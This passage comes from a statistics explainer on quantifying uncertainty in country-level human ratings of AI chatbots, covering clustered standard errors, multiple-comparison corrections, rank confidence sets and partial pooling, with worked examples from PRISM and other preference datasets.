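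1. Subtract the overall mean from every rating.
2. Add up the results for each rater.
3. Square each rater's total and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by the number of ratings.

In step 2, a rater's differences from the overall mean largely cancel if the answers vary independently around it, but add up to a large total if the answers all fall on the same side of it. For the six raters, the standard error is 7.0 points. The usual small-sample correction multiplies the variance by 6/5, which raises the standard error to 7.6. Averaging by rater gives the same result because every rater gave ten ratings.

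The correction can be large. Miller applied it to DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and the standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times the naive one. Kirk and colleagues clustered their standard errors by rater when they analysed who raises which topics in PRISM.

Cluster-robust standard errors become unreliable when some raters contribute far more than others. In the previous section's example, ten raters gave 20 ratings each, averaging 60, and one gave 200, averaging 90. The mean of all the ratings is 75, with a cluster-robust standard error of 8.3 points. The *cluster jackknife* instead computes the standard error from how far the mean moves when each rater is left out in turn. Leaving out the heaviest rater moves the mean from 75 to 60, and the standard error rises to 14.5 points. Averaging by rater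 first lowers the standard error to 2.7 points, because each rater then counts equally.

*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) lists two situations where the usual methods fail, including this one, where one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) reports that using a t value does not always solve the problem when clusters are few or very unequal. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, simulations since 2002 suggest that the jackknife version is typically the most reliable of the three common cluster-robust formulas, though sometimes too cautious.

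They also recommend the *wild cluster bootstrap* in most cases. To test whether the country is evenly split, an analyst measures how far each of the six raters lies from 50%: +40, +30, +20, +10, 0 and −10 points, a mean of +15. If there were no preference, each distance could as easily have had the opposite sign. Flipping the signs in every possible way gives 64 patterns. In 12 of them (19%), the mean is at least 15 points from 50%, so a result like this would be unsurprising in an evenly split country.

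These problems don't stop abruptly at any particular number of raters. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of which infographics people prefer, had 65 participants, more than PRISM has from all but four birth countries. It still cautions that ordinary cluster-robust standard errors can be biased at that size, and suggests the jackknife or the wild cluster bootstrap.

The fourth method is a *mixed model*, which estimates the sources of variation directly. Saakyan and colleagues use this form for ratings on a scale:

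rating = overall mean + rater effect + item effect + remainder

The software estimates the variance of each part and uses these variances to compute the standard error of the mean. The model can handle cases where raters gave different numbers of ratings or where only some raters saw an item. It can also include country effects, which a later section uses to share information between countries.

A random-effects model has to estimate the variance between raters, which is a weakness when there are few of them. If that estimate is zero, the standard error is the same as the naive one. Six raters are barely enough by the rule of thumb that Saakyan and colleagues cite, which is that estimates can be imprecise with fewer than about six groups. They avoided random effects for variables with fewer groups than that.

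A Bayesian mixed model reduces this danger by averaging over many plausible values of the variance instead of relying on one. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that intervals with ordinary clustered errors missed the true value too often in small samples. Only the Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison somewhat favoured that model because the simulated data followed its assumptions. The clustered intervals also had no t correction. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ordinary clustered errors than against the t interval or the jackknife.

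For a simple average in a country with 15 to 50 raters, a sensible default is to average each rater's responses and compute a t interval from those rater averages. This requires no estimate of ρ, and a reader can check it with a calculator. The bootstrap and the mixed model are worth the extra work when the figure is more complicated or when the items add uncertainty.

### When the items are a sample too

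The intervals above account for the sampling of raters but not of questions. They are adequate for a claim about the particular questions the raters answered. But a claim about what people in a country generally find upsetting, or which chatbot they prefer, also depends on which questions the researchers happened to pick. Miller treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions.

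If n raters all judge the same k items, the variance of the mean is

rater variance / n + item variance / k + remainder variance / (nk)

The Severity data show how much the middle term can matter. People in eight countries rated how upsetting each of 66 harmful topics was, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Saakyan and colleagues estimated the variance at about 0.48 between raters, 0.17 between topics and 0.77 for the remainder. The table uses these values for a hypothetical country whose raters all judge the same 20 topics.

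| Raters | Naive interval | Raters as a sample | Raters and topics as samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.10 | ±0.28 | ±0.34 |
| 300 | ±0.03 | ±0.08 | ±0.20 |

With 25 raters, the choice of topics adds little to the uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between people, but with 300 raters it more than doubles the width of the interval. Adding more raters can't bring the interval below ±0.18 if the 20 topics stay the same. Similarly, collecting more ratings from the same 50 people can't make up for having so few raters.

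In some datasets, ratings vary much more between items than between people. In NLPositionality's hate-speech ratings, the variance between posts is about seven times the variance between raters, so researchers estimating how often people find such posts hateful would often gain more from adding posts than from adding raters.

PRISM needs no separate correction for its prompts because its raters wrote their own. A new sample of raters would also mean new prompts, so the differences between raters' averages already include the effect of what each person chose to ask. Averaging by rater or bootstrapping whole raters therefore accounts for variation in both raters and prompts. However, almost every prompt has only one rater, so a mixed model cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the rest of that person's rating.

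### What the interval means for volunteers

The 95% in a confidence interval is the share of intervals, computed from repeated random samples, that would contain the true value, but PRISM's raters were volunteers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that paid online raters may have different incentives from wider populations.

The interval still shows how much the figure would vary if the researchers recruited different people in the same way, but it leaves out the error caused by differences between the people who volunteer and the rest of the country. Reweighting the raters to a census, which a later section covers, can correct some of that error but usually widens the interval.

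Even the narrower meaning can require a hypothetical population. If all 11 of Iceland's eligible Prolific workers had taken part, their average would have had no sampling error as an estimate for the pool. An interval would make sense only if the 11 were treated as a sample from a larger group, such as all the English-speaking Icelanders who might have joined Prolific.

The calculations also assume that raters are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions, and see similar content. A political scandal in the news during the week of a study, for example, may push all of a country's raters in the same direction. A correlation of just 0.02 between raters would reduce the effective sample size from 50 to 25, or from 300 to 43. Nobody yet knows how large such correlations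 are in preference data. Researchers cannot detect them from one country's ratings in a single week, because an influence that moves all raters equally does not make them differ. They could check by recruiting raters in several batches, weeks apart.

For the country where nine of 15 raters preferred A, the Wilson interval suggests that between 36% and 80% of people like those who took part prefer A. Applying that range to all adults in the country requires evidence that the volunteers' preferences resemble everyone else's.

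## Testing differences among dozens of countries

A comparison between two countries contains the sampling noise of both. The two samples are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

When two estimates are equally precise, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times the standard error of either one. Suppose 60 raters in each of two countries score the same model, and the raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each country's mean then has a standard error of 2.6 points, and the difference between the means has a standard error of 3.7 points. If the means are 60 and 68, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.8 to 15.2 points.

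The *p-value*, about 0.03 here, is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the two countries were truly the same. Researchers conventionally call a difference *significant* when its p-value is below 0.05, that is, when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

### Two countries

Two countries' 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the countries is significant, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, can miss significant differences. In the example, the intervals run from 55 to 65 and from 63 to 73, yet the difference is significant. With equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the means are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but the difference becomes significant at about 2.8. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a p-value of about 0.01 for intervals that just touch and 0.05 for intervals that overlap by about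 half the length of one arm. Separate intervals are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping ones are inconclusive without an interval for the difference itself.

Another common mistake is to test each country separately and compare which results are significant. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*, use two estimates of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. If these were model A's leads over model B in two countries, in percentage points, the lead of 25 would be significant (p = 0.01) and the lead of 10 would not (p = 0.32), so a report might conclude that only the first country prefers A. But the leads differ by 15 points with a standard error of 14 (p = 0.29), which is hardly any evidence that the countries differ.

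Two countries with the same preferences can produce very different p-values. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that if two copies of the same experiment give p = 0.2 and p = 0.005, the difference between their results is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

Testing each country separately against 50% can make countries with the same preference appear to differ, and it produces more of these false differences as the number of countries grows. Suppose 60% of people prefer A in each of 30 countries, and each country has 60 raters who choose once. The Wilson interval will exclude 50% in about ten countries. A map would show those countries as preferring A and the other 20 or so as having no clear preference, although the share of people who prefer A is the same in all 30.

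The *power* of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when a true difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a true difference of at least 2.8 standard errors. With n raters in each country, that is 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations of the raters' averages.

| Raters in each country | Smallest difference, in standard deviations | On a score with a standard deviation of 20 | As shares preferring A, one choice each |
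|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.02 | 20 points | 27% and 73% |
| 60 | 0.51 | 10 points | 38% and 62% |
| 300 | 0.23 | 5 points | 44% and 56% |

Using t values raises the first figure slightly, to 1.06. Only seven of PRISM's birth countries have even 60 raters.

A large sample in one country does little to make up for a small one in the other. With 15 raters in each country, the smallest detectable difference is 1.02 standard deviations. Raising one country's sample to 300 lowers it to 0.74, and an unlimited sample would lower it only to 0.72. A crossed design, in which raters in both countries judge the same answers, also helps, because an unusually good batch of answers raises both countries' means and mostly cancels out of the difference.

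True differences between countries are probably much smaller than most country samples can detect. As the previous section noted, cultural zones explain 1% to 5% of the variance between raters, which implies a typical gap between two zones of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 standard deviations. A study with 15 raters per country will usually miss gaps of this size, though particular pairs of countries may differ by more.

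### From one comparison to 435

Thirty countries form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If no two countries truly differ, each pair still has a 5% chance of a significant result, so an analyst who tests them all should expect about 22 false findings and has about a 98% chance of at least one.

These false findings cluster by country, because each country belongs to 29 pairs. Among 30 identical countries with equally large samples, the one with the highest mean will typically lie about two standard errors above the true value by luck alone and differ "significantly" from about seven of the others. A reader could easily mistake this for a consistent pattern and conclude that the country is special, when all seven results depend on the same few dozen raters, who happened to be lenient.

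Testing each country against a fixed value, such as an even split between A and B, requires far fewer tests than comparing every pair of countries. With 30 independent tests at the 5% level and no true preference in any country, the expected number of false findings is 1.5. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

An overall test checks only whether the countries differ at all. The analyst takes each country's distance from the precision-weighted mean of all the countries, divides it by the country's standard error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If 30 countries are identical, the total should be about 29, and it will exceed 42.6 only 5% of the time. That limit is reliable only if the standard errors are precisely estimated. With 15 raters per country, it is safer to shuffle the country labels among the raters a few thousand times, keeping each rater's answers together,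 and count how often the shuffled data produce a total at least as large as the real one.

Saakyan and colleagues test for differences among all cultural zones at once. They model the safety ratings with and without the raters' zones, then check whether including the zones improves the fit by more than chance would. The improvement was significant in six of eight datasets, including PRISM (p = 0.003). This is evidence that ratings vary with culture, but it doesn't show which zones differ.

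An overall test of whether any country has a preference can also disagree with the separate tests for each country, as *Statistical paradoxes and omnibus tests* explains. If two countries' estimates both lie 1.8 standard errors from an even split between A and B, neither is significant alone, because the threshold is 1.96. But the squares of these distances sum to 6.5, above the 5% limit of 6.0 for two estimates, so the overall test is significant. If one estimate instead lies 2.2 standard errors from the split and the other lies exactly at it, the first country's separate test is significant but the overall test is not.

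Some analysts run an overall test first and, if it is significant, compare pairs of countries without correcting for multiple comparisons. This limits false findings when no country differs from any other. It fails when one country is truly unusual, because that country alone can make the overall test significant and lead the analyst to test every pair without correction. The other 29 countries form 406 pairs. If those countries are identical, the analyst should expect about 20 false findings among them when testing at the 5% level.

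### Three corrections

Corrections for multiple comparisons require a smaller p-value from each test. Suppose an analyst makes ten comparisons, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds that six are below 0.05.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
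| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | none |
| 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | none |
| 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

**Bonferroni** divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold for each p-value is 0.005, and two meet it. It keeps the chance of at least one false finding, called the *familywise error rate*, at or below 5%. This holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters when hundreds of pairwise comparisons involve the same countries.

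**Holm** gives the same guarantee with less strict limits. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, the third below 0.05/8, and so on, and the analyst stops at the first failure. Here the third p-value, 0.012, exceeds its limit of 0.0063, so again only two pass. If it had been 0.006, it would have passed under Holm but not under Bonferroni. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except its simplicity.

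**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all differences declared real. With ten comparisons, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.05 × 1/10, for the next 0.05 × 2/10, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values real. Here that p-value is 0.019, the fourth smallest, so four differences are declared real. If the third p-value had been 0.016, it would have exceeded its limit of 0.015, but that difference would still have been declared real because the fourth p-value is within its limit of 0.02.

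Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% allows, on average, about two false findings in a list of 40. This is an average over many studies, so a particular list can contain more. If no country truly differs, every finding is false, and the chance of reporting any is at most 5%.

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a US government agency, faces the same problem when it compares test scores between groups of pupils. According to its *The False Discovery Rate (FDR) Procedure*, NCES began using Benjamini–Hochberg in 1998 to gain power, since familywise procedures are conservative when there are many comparisons. Saakyan and colleagues also used it, correcting across the eight datasets for each research question. When they tested whether culture changes the effect of age, gender and ethnicity on ratings, the p-value for the DIVE image ratings was 0.045. This was not significant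 after the correction, because the second smallest of the eight p-values had to be below 0.0125.

The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg assumed independent tests, and later work extended it to some kinds of dependence. Comparisons between pairs of countries don't clearly meet either condition. A more cautious version works under any dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 435 pairs, the limits become 6.7 times stricter. In simulations with pairwise comparisons, the ordinary version has kept the false discovery rate below its target, so the cautious one is seldom necessary.

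Familywise corrections across 435 pairs greatly reduce power. The Bonferroni threshold falls to about 0.0001, and keeping 80% power takes 2.8 times as many raters. With 15 raters per country, the smallest detectable difference rises from 1.02 to about 1.7 standard deviations. Running fewer tests recovers much of the lost power. Comparing each country with the average of the other 29 takes only 30 tests, and that average adds almost no noise. The smallest detectable difference with 15 raters is then about 1.05 standard deviations after a Bonferroni correction, although a country will usually be closer to the average than to the country most unlike it.

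Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple comparisons at all. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) says in its subtitle that using error rates for a whole family of tests to judge individual hypotheses is a fallacy. This position is reasonable for a comparison chosen in advance. If a company planned to compare Chile with Mexico because it is about to open offices in both, it gets the same evidence about that pair whether or not its analyst later tests the 434 other pairs. But if the analyst picks Chile and Mexico because they had the smallest of 435 p-values, the ordinary p-value no longer describes how surprising the result is.

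### Comparisons that nobody counts

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the analyst enters the true number of comparisons, which is often much larger than the number in the published table. PRISM has 21 models and three types of conversation. An analyst can define country by birth or residence, and can compare mean scores or win rates. That makes 21 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 252 possible tests for a single pair of countries. If the countries don't differ, about 13 of these should be significant at the 5% level. An analyst who reports only the most striking result may remember making one comparison, and so fail to correct for the others.

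*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a published study of whether attractive parents have more daughters. The study rated people's attractiveness from 1 to 5, compared the top category with everyone else, and found a difference of eight percentage points in the share of girls, with a p-value of 0.015. The researcher could also have grouped the five categories differently, or used other waves of the survey or their average. Gelman and colleagues count 20 plausible comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for that many lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, so the difference is not significant.

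This can happen without a deliberate search. Gelman (2017) attributes many of the significant results in unreliable research to flexible decisions about processing and analyzing data. With ratings, these decisions include which raters to exclude for inattention, how large a gap in scores counts as a win, and whether to look at women or young people separately. Each decision may seem sensible on its own, but an analyst who makes it after seeing the results can pick whichever option gives a clearer difference.

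The number of comparisons grows fastest when researchers compare countries item by item. CREHate has five countries and 1,580 posts, which makes 10 pairs of countries for each post and 15,800 comparisons in total. A list of the posts on which countries differ most will include many whose differences are due to chance.

Saakyan and colleagues sorted countries into four quadrants by their answers to values surveys, then searched six datasets for items that a majority in one quadrant would find unsafe and majorities in the other three would not. They flagged an item when the estimated probability of such a split was above 50%. This flagged roughly 10% of items in most of the datasets, and a stricter threshold flagged about 3%. They included quadrants with as few as three raters.

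Some flags are bound to be due to chance. Suppose half of all people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, and three raters from each quadrant judge it. The item is flagged if, for example, all three raters from one quadrant call it unsafe but only one from the other does. The chance of a flag is 22%, although the quadrants do not differ. This example is unfavorable because opinion is evenly split and most real items had more raters. Items that nearly everyone agrees on are rarely flagged by chance. The flags are therefore useful for choosing which items to send to more raters, as Saakyan and colleagues propose, but the 10% is not the share of items on which cultures are known to disagree.

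Researchers usually guard against false positives by specifying the main comparison before looking at the ratings, including the two countries, the items, the measure and the rules for excluding raters. Any difference they find later is a hypothesis to test with new raters. A single planned test on new data needs no correction, no matter how many comparisons they looked at before choosing it. Holding back half of the existing raters for this test also works in a country with many raters, but it leaves seven or eight people in a country that started with 15.

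### How uncertain a ranking is

The highest and lowest countries in a ranking attract the most attention, but their estimates are also the most affected by chance. If 30 countries have identical preferences and equally precise estimates, the highest and lowest estimates will differ by about 4.1 standard errors on average. Suppose exactly half of the people in every country prefer model A, and 15 raters from each country make one choice each. Each country's estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the ranking will typically run from about 24% to 76%. With 300 raters per country, it would still run from about 44% to 56%.

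An ordinary test between the top and bottom countries can make a chance difference look significant, because it assumes that the analyst chose the pair without seeing the results. For example, a gap of 4.1 times a single country's standard error gives a p-value of about 0.004. When sample sizes vary, the countries with the fewest raters tend to fill both ends of the ranking, since their estimates vary the most. The ten countries that appear to prefer A most may therefore be largely those with few raters.

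*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows how to compute a *confidence set* for a rank, which is like a confidence interval but contains positions in the ranking. The paper illustrates the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by a measure of upward mobility between generations.

| Area | Estimate | Standard error | Observed rank | 95% confidence set |
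|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 to 5 |

For Trenton, the steps are:

1. Compute the difference between Trenton and each of the other four areas, with intervals wide enough that all four contain the true differences at once in 95% of samples.
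2. Count the areas that are clearly higher. Only Linton is, so Trenton can rank second at best.
3. Count the areas that are clearly lower. Only Albany is, so Trenton can rank fourth at worst.

To find the interval width for the first step, a computer simulates the sampling noise many times and records the largest of the four errors in each run, measured in standard errors. It then uses the value that only 5% of runs exceed. Intervals for a claim about one country need to cover only the comparisons that involve it, so they are narrower than intervals for a claim about the whole table, which have to cover every pair.

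The simpler method of repeatedly resampling the raters and recording each country's rank is unreliable when countries are close together. (This corrects the previous section, which listed ranks among the figures that suit the bootstrap.) The new samples are drawn from the observed data, so a country that came first by luck stays near the top in most of them, and the range of its ranks is too narrow. Mogstad and colleagues note that PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, has used this kind of bootstrap for its published ranges.

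PISA also shows that ranks remain uncertain even with good data. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), which describes free software for these methods, analyzes the 2018 mathematics scores of 37 countries. Chile scored 417 and Canada 512, each with a standard error of 2.4 points, which is far more precise than any preference dataset is for most of its countries. Even so, 12 countries could belong to the true top five. The United Kingdom ranked 13th, with a confidence set from 7 to 23. Ranks were clear only at the ends of the table. At the bottom, Colombia was last, and the confidence sets for Mexico and Chile each contained two positions.

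With 30 countries and 15 raters in each, two countries' sample means would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations before a ranking of all 30 could place one above the other with confidence. If true differences are as small as those between cultural zones, few pairs or none will differ by that much, and most of the confidence sets for rank will run from 1 to 30, so the ranking will contain almost no information about the countries' order.

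Decisions based on such rankings can favor places that are no better than the others. Mogstad and colleagues re-examine an experiment in the Seattle area that helped low-income families move to neighborhoods whose estimated upward mobility was in the top third of the county. Those neighborhoods did not have significantly higher mobility than the rest, so the families may have moved to places that were no better on this measure. Similarly, a developer who adapts a chatbot for the ten countries at the top of a preference ranking could be choosing countries where the preference is no stronger than elsewhere.

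### Wrong directions and exaggerated sizes

Even when two countries truly differ, a statistically significant estimate of the difference can be badly misleading. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define two errors that such an estimate can contain. A *sign error* (type S) means that the estimate points in the wrong direction, as when Chileans appear to like a model more than Mexicans do but actually like it less. A *magnitude error* (type M) means that the estimated size is far off. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true difference.

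Both follow from statistical power. The table applies their method to two countries whose true means differ by 0.2 standard deviations, which is in the range the cultural-zone results suggest.

| Raters in each country | Chance of a significant result | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.5% | 7% | 4.4 |
| 60 | 19% | 0.6% | 2.3 |
| 300 | 69% | almost none | 1.2 |

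With 15 raters per country, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 standard deviations, so an estimate must reach 0.72 to be significant. Any significant estimate is therefore at least 3.6 times the true difference in magnitude. As a rough guide, Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and sign errors when it is below 10%.

They apply the method to the study of attractive parents, which had nearly 3,000 respondents. That sample was too small for the difference it had to detect, because the standard error of the difference was 3.3 percentage points and other research suggests that the true difference is well under one point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

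The calculation needs a plausible true difference from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. For preference data, other multi-country datasets can supply a value, although the figure of 0.2 comes from safety ratings across cultural zones. Two countries may differ more on other questions, such as whether a chatbot should draw on religion when it comforts someone. If the true difference were 1.02 standard deviations, 15 raters per country would give 80% power, an exaggeration ratio of about 1.1 and practically no sign errors.

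Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the number of sign errors but increase the exaggeration in the differences that remain significant. With a Bonferroni correction for 435 pairs, the estimated difference between two countries with 15 raters each has to reach about 1.4 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations, every significant estimate is at least seven times too large.

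### Pooling as an alternative to correction

Gelman and colleagues argue that corrections for multiple comparisons address the wrong problem. These corrections protect against declaring a difference when the true difference is exactly zero, but Gelman and colleagues see little reason to believe that two schools, states or countries are ever exactly alike. They think researchers should worry instead about getting the sign or size of a difference wrong. They recommend estimating all the groups in one multilevel model, which moves the estimates towards each other. This is called partial pooling.

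Pooling reduces the gap between two countries by more than it reduces the uncertainty about that gap, so fewer pairs appear to differ. For equally precise estimates, it multiplies the number of standard errors between two countries by

1 / √(1 + sampling variance / between-country variance)

Suppose the true country means have a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale where individual raters' averages have a standard deviation of 1. With 15 raters per country, partial pooling multiplies the gap between two countries, measured in standard errors, by 0.50. A gap of 2.9 standard errors in the raw data therefore shrinks to about 1.5 and is no longer significant. With 300 raters per country, the multiplier is 0.93, so the comparison hardly changes. If the true means are identical, the estimated between-country variance will usually be close to zero, and nearly all the apparent differences will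 disappear.

A Bonferroni correction depends only on the number of tests, while the amount of pooling depends on how much the data vary beyond what noise would produce. Pooling also shrinks inflated estimates, which a Bonferroni correction leaves unchanged.

Gelman and colleagues tested the idea by simulating eight schools that coached pupils for a college entrance exam. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points and the estimates had standard errors of 9 to 18, so the estimates varied more from noise than from real differences between schools. They ran 1,000 simulations and compared all 28 pairs of schools in each.

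| | Separate estimates, uncorrected | Partially pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs declared different | 7% | 0.5% |
| Of those, pairs with the correct sign | 63% | 89% |
| Simulations with at least one pair declared different | 47% | 5% |

With the spread of the true effects doubled, the uncorrected method classified 12% of pairs as different, and 86% of those differences had the correct sign. Pooling classified only 3% of pairs as different, but 96% of those differences had the correct sign.

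Pooling can also detect more differences than a multiple-comparisons correction. Gelman and colleagues compared US states on fourth-grade mathematics scores, where the samples are large and the states clearly differ. With a multilevel model, they identified more differing pairs of states than NCES did with its false discovery rate correction. In their view, the correction lost power by guarding against the possibility that all states are equal, which was already ruled out by the data.

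The simple model treats the groups as *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, nobody has reason to expect one to be higher than another. This seldom holds for countries, since an analyst may well expect Australia to resemble New Zealand more than Mexico. The model can include such knowledge, but the analyst has to choose how. Structured comparisons are harder still. Gelman and colleagues give the example of five outcomes, three treatments, two sexes and four racial groups, and say they would not treat the 120 combinations as exchangeable. They also concede that a classical correction may be reasonable when true differences are practically zero, as in the study of attractive parents.

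The eight-school result somewhat favors pooling, since the simulated effects came from the same bell curve that the model assumes. Real countries may include one far from all the others. With 15 raters and a between-country standard deviation of 0.15, the model keeps only about a quarter of a country's distance from the mean. A country whose true value is one standard deviation above the rest would appear, on average, only a quarter of a standard deviation above them. Pooling makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can make the estimate for an unusual country with few raters worse.

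Unlike Holm's method, a pooled model does not guarantee that the chance of any false finding among a particular set of countries stays below 5%. Someone who must defend a yes-or-no statement, such as that a chatbot treats users in two named countries equally well, may want that guarantee more than the most accurate estimates. A pooled model also accounts only for the comparisons it contains. If an analyst fits 21 pooled models, one for each chatbot in PRISM, and publishes only the one with the widest spread of countries, none of the models accounts for the selection among chatbots.

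## How much of the reported difference between countries is noise

Country averages based on few raters are more spread out than the countries' true values, because each average includes a sampling error that raises or lowers it. An analyst can estimate how much of the total variance comes from these errors, though not which countries they have moved. Subtracting the error variance from the total leaves an estimate of the between-country variance, which also determines how far partial pooling should move each country's estimate.

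### Subtracting the noise

Sampling errors are unrelated to the true values, so the variances add:

variance of the country estimates ≈ variance of the true values + average sampling variance

The left side comes from the published averages, and the last term is the mean of the squared standard errors. Subtracting the last term from the left side gives the between-country variance.

Suppose 30 countries' mean scores for a model have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each mean has a standard error of 7. (If raters' personal averages have a standard deviation of 20, that standard error corresponds to about eight raters per country.) Subtracting the sampling variance of 49 from the observed variance of 64 leaves a true variance of about 15, which is a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Only 23% of the observed variance comes from true differences between countries. Two countries picked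 at random would typically differ by about 9 points in the published table, but their true values would differ by only about 4.

How much of the reported difference between countries is real depends on the number of raters per country and on how much the countries truly differ. The table gives true differences relative to the spread of individual raters' averages.

| Raters per country | True spread of 0.15 standard deviations | True spread of 0.3 | True spread of 0.5 |
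|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% real | 57% real | 79% real |
| 60 | 57% real | 84% real | 94% real |
| 300 | 87% real | 96% real | 99% real |

The subtraction is accurate only if the standard errors are correct. Suppose each rater in the example gave 20 ratings with an intraclass correlation of 0.2, and the analyst treated all the ratings as independent. The standard error would be 3.2 points instead of 7, and the analyst would conclude that 84% of the variance, rather than 23%, was real.

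When countries have different numbers of raters, the analyst has to average the squared standard errors, not the standard errors. If half the countries have a standard error of 4 and half have one of 10, the average standard error is 7, which gives 49 when squared, but the average squared standard error is 58. With an observed variance of 64 between countries, the estimated true variance is therefore 6 instead of 15. The analyst can't calculate a standard error for a country with one rater. They can use the typical spread among raters in other countries, but single-rater averages are so noisy that leaving them out is usually better.

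The result is also imprecise when there are few countries. With 30 countries, a 95% interval for the true spread in the example runs from zero to about 8 points. Sometimes the observed variance is smaller than the sampling variance, so the subtraction gives a negative number. Researchers usually report this as zero, which means that no differences were detected, not that the countries are identical.

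"Real" in this calculation means only that the differences would reappear if researchers recruited new raters in the same way. If Chileans keep the slider closer to the middle than Australians do, or if one country's volunteers are unusually keen on AI, the resulting differences count as real.

### Split halves and shuffled labels

An analyst can also estimate the real share without computing any standard errors:

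1. Divide each country's raters into two random halves, keeping each rater's ratings together.
2. Compute each country's average in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of averages across countries.
4. Convert this correlation, r, into a value for the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r).

The two halves have independent sampling errors, so only true differences between countries make their averages correlate. The formula converts that correlation into the *reliability* of the full averages, which is the share of their variance that is real. In the example, halving the raters doubles the sampling variance to 98, so the correlation would be about 15 / (15 + 98), or 0.13. This gives a reliability of 0.23, which matches the earlier 23%.

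The result of a single split depends partly on chance, so it helps to average over many splits. But averaging doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which raters happened to take part. With 30 countries, a correlation of 0.13 has a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.47.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, applied this check to a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Respondents rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing and reading a newspaper, are in ten situations. Each combination of behavior and situation received a median of 54 ratings per society. On average, sampling noise made up about a fifth of the variance between societies.

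That leaves about 80% of the variance as real, far more than in the invented example, because the survey had more people per society and societies evidently differ a good deal over everyday behavior. If every society's average had come from 54 ratings, an 80% real share would imply a true spread between societies of roughly 0.28 standard deviations. With that spread and only 15 ratings per society, nearly half of the variance would have been noise.

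Noise affected the paper's main comparison, which concerned how well language models estimate these norms. The models' estimates varied between societies 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did. But part of the survey's spread was noise, and once Eriksson and colleagues removed it, the figures rose to between 47% and 54%. Noise also limits how well any prediction can match the survey. Predictions that equaled every society's true value would, on average, have a correlation of only 0.90 with the survey averages. In the example with 30 countries, that correlation would be 0.48.

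Both halves of a split sample come from the same recruitment, so comparing them cannot detect a bias they share. On average, 70% of respondents in each society were students. Eriksson and colleagues also cite comparisons with nationally representative surveys on three questions about values, where the societies' averages correlated at 0.73 to 0.85. Those correlations are some evidence that the samples capture differences between whole populations, although the questions were not about everyday behavior.

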